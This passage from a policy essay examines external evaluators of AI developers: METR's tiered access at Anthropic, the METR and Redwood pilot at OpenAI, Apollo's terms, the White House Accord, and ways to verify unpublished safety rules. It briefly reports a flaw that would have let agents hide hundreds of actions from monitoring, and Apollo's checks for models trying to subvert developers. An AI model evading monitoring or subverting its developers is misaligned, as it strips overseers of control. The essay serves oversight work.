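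METR still has no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Each exclusion is easy to defend, but each also limits which internal commitments METR can check. Without customer data, METR would have trouble checking whether Anthropic enforces an unpublished limit on what a particular customer may do. It also could not directly verify a promise to avoid designs whose reasoning nobody can read, because that would require seeing the architecture.

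Excluding privileged material could matter most for overrides. Murati's dispute with Altman was about whether OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a model to skip a safety board. If the same question arose at Anthropic, METR could look for the board's approval but probably could not read the lawyers' advice. A company could also hide awkward exceptions from an evaluator by handling them through its legal department, although METR could report that the company had claimed privilege where METR expected a test record.

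Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access for outside evaluators. Those in the lowest tier conduct narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. METR is in the highest tier. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture.

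METR published reviews of two other sections of the August report on 20 October and 5 November. In such reviews, the reviewer mainly assesses whether the company's argument about a risk is sound. Checking whether staff followed a particular internal rule is closer to an audit. METR's right to publish on Anthropic's practices appears to cover such checks, but METR has not yet published a finding on an unpublished Anthropic rule.

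### OpenAI's pilot and the agreements of November

OpenAI tried a more restricted arrangement between 21 July and 11 August, when METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to test the company's system for monitoring AI agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff, but that they were accompanied on site and their OpenAI-issued devices never left the premises.

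METR and Redwood found several new flaws, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI received a 61-page report and said it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. They had agreed to publish only a broad summary, which OpenAI could redact, and they could not independently disclose the redactions. If the summary skips a subject, readers therefore cannot tell whether the researchers found nothing or OpenAI removed what they found.

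METR's report on the Hugging Face attack gave readers more information. It opens with a statement that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, "OpenAI redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reproduces this statement. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement of what was important, but they know that METR was free to make the statement. Including the same sentence at the top of every evaluator's report would be almost no burden on a developer, and readers could treat its absence as a warning.

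On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, to examine models during training and internal use. Apollo will have a team of six inside the company for four months. It plans to assess four claims, including that no model has tried to subvert its developers during internal use, and to publish two reports. Under Apollo's terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions.

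Apollo's terms are stricter for what it learns from employees. It may publish such information only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish the same fact independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a manager waived test X. If Apollo finds the waiver in a log, it can report it. Otherwise it has to ask OpenAI to attest to the waiver, and if OpenAI declines, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how this limits its conclusions. These terms protect OpenAI from unfounded gossip, and readers would learn something from a refusal. But the request would reveal to OpenAI that somebody had talked about the waiver, and perhaps who.

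| Arrangement | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One narrow review | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, close to employee level | No veto; METR can question redactions in public |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July and August | Two people, accompanied on site | Broad summary; no independent disclosure of redactions |
| Apollo at OpenAI, from November | Six people, selected models and records | Two reports; Apollo can explain the effect of redactions |

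Mowshowitz welcomes the four agreements and thinks OpenAI chose its assessors well. But he argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise on 12 September to match Anthropic's pledge of embedded evaluators with employee-level access. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's promise. Mowshowitz hopes OpenAI will use the pilot as a step towards keeping that promise.

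### The White House Accord

Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, and the White House released it (*White House releases ‘Accord’ between billionaire AI execs*, Forbes, 2026). The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump has called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

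The published accord is one page long and does not specify how the audits should work, according to Reuters. The companies can therefore decide what an auditor examines, how long the audit lasts and what the public learns. A company could hire a firm to check a single procedure, keep the report private and still claim to have an external auditor.

OpenAI and Anthropic have named their evaluators, so outsiders can look up who they are and who funds them. It is less clear who will audit the other four signatories, though Google and Meta joined OpenAI and Anthropic in taking part in METR's first Frontier Risk Report. All four companies let METR test internal models and review non-public evidence, and each received a private report. According to METR, the companies approved which non-public evidence it could disclose but had no editorial control. The accord does not appear to oblige them to repeat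 the exercise.

### Publishing the overrides but not the rule

A company that will not publish a rule could still publish some facts about it. For test X, the yearly notice might read as follows.

- **Rule:** staff may not use a new model internally before it passes a specified safety test.
- **Owner:** the head of safety.
- **Decisions under the rule this year:** 14.
- **Overrides:** 2, both by the chief executive.
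- **Verdict:** a named evaluator read the full rule, checked all 14 decisions and found no unrecorded breach.

The notice goes further than the yearly report Turner designed for Google's AI staff, because the public could read it and an outsider would have checked the count. It leaves out the contents of the test, the pass mark and the names of the models. It would satisfy some reasons for confidentiality better than others.

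| Reason for keeping the rule private | Does the notice meet it? |
|---|---|
| Security | Mostly, since an attacker learns that a safeguard exists but not how it works |
| Trade secrets | Yes, as long as the evaluator keeps them |
| Fear of lawsuits | Partly, since the text stays private but the overrides become public evidence |
| Freedom to change the rule | Mostly, though the evaluator will notice a change |
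| Fear of looking hypocritical | No, since any override invites the charge |

A company that mainly fears embarrassment will therefore still object. The objection has some merit, because journalists may treat two overrides as a scandal even if both were sensible. The company could add a sentence explaining each override, for example that the chief executive let a dozen engineers use an untested model to repair a security flaw.

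Readers also couldn't tell from the notice how demanding the rule is. A company with a hard test and two overrides would look worse than one with a trivial test and none, so publishing only the number of overrides would tempt managers to make the test easier. The evaluator should therefore give a verdict on both the rule and the company's compliance with it. A review like Anthropic's yearly one, which covers only compliance, would miss this problem.

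A company could help outsiders detect secret amendments to an unpublished rule by publishing a cryptographic hash of the document on the day it adopts the rule. A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from the text. Changing even a comma produces a completely different string, and nobody can work backwards from the string to the text. The company would first add some random characters to the document, so that outsiders could not test guesses at a short rule. If an evaluator or a court later obtained the document, it could confirm that this was the version the company had adopted. If the company published a new hash, the public would know that the rule had changed, but not whether it had become weaker.

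Selective disclosure is harder to prevent. A developer with 30 internal safety rules might publish notices for only the five it always follows. To prevent this, the evaluator would need the full list and permission to publish how many rules it contains.

METR has already done something similar for redactions. It read Anthropic's unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and assessed the company's redactions by four criteria, including their scope and whether METR agreed with the publicly stated reasons for them (METR 2026). This gave readers an outside opinion on text they could not see. With a verdict on test X, readers would have to take more on trust. They would know the judge and perhaps the deadline, but would have to trust the evaluator on the base and the measure, the other two things outsiders need to know about a promise.

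### Evaluators who need to be invited back

That trust is hard to give when the company can end the evaluator's access. METR and Redwood were unusually candid about such pressure in their report on the Hugging Face attack. According to Reuters, they stood by their findings but said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. They had changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments.

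Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". Even without a threat from the developer, an evaluator who wants to return next year may describe a skipped test as an "area for improvement", and readers who cannot see the records will not know how serious the omission was.

The usual reply is that evaluators have reputations to protect and do not depend on the developers for money. That is truer of METR than of most, though it would struggle to do its work without free tokens and access. Its experience at OpenAI is also evidence against the fear that criticism will lead to exclusion. METR and Redwood published the flaws in OpenAI's monitoring on 22 October, and OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR less than four weeks later. Redwood was not among the four assessors, but no public evidence connects this with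 OpenAI's reported suspicion of Greenblatt over the Astra leak.

A developer also has a reason not to expel a respected evaluator, because customers and legislators will ask why it did. This deters the developer only while the evaluator is free to announce that it has left and explain the reason. If the agreement ended quietly, outsiders would assume that somebody was still checking.

Outside reviewers can also have too few people for the work. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," said Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects METR's team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security, quoted in the same article, called the access arrangement "the best news I’ve seen all week". Krell is probably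 right about a full audit of Anthropic. But six people could easily check a rule like test X, which might involve only a few dozen decisions a year, if they had chosen it in advance.

Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the inspectors whom regulators place permanently in the largest banks, according to UA.News. But a bank cannot choose its inspector or dismiss one for being too strict, and METR lacks that protection. More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, have asked in an open letter for broad access to developers, independent control of findings and protection from retaliation. A developer could grant all three by contract, but could also decline to renew the contract when it expires.

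California's legislators dropped a yearly audit requirement that might have forced companies to give embedded evaluators access. Without a law, a company can still let someone other than the managers under review choose the evaluator. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can already request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. If ending an embedded evaluator's access also required the Trust's approval, METR could criticise Anthropic's executives without depending on them to invite it back.
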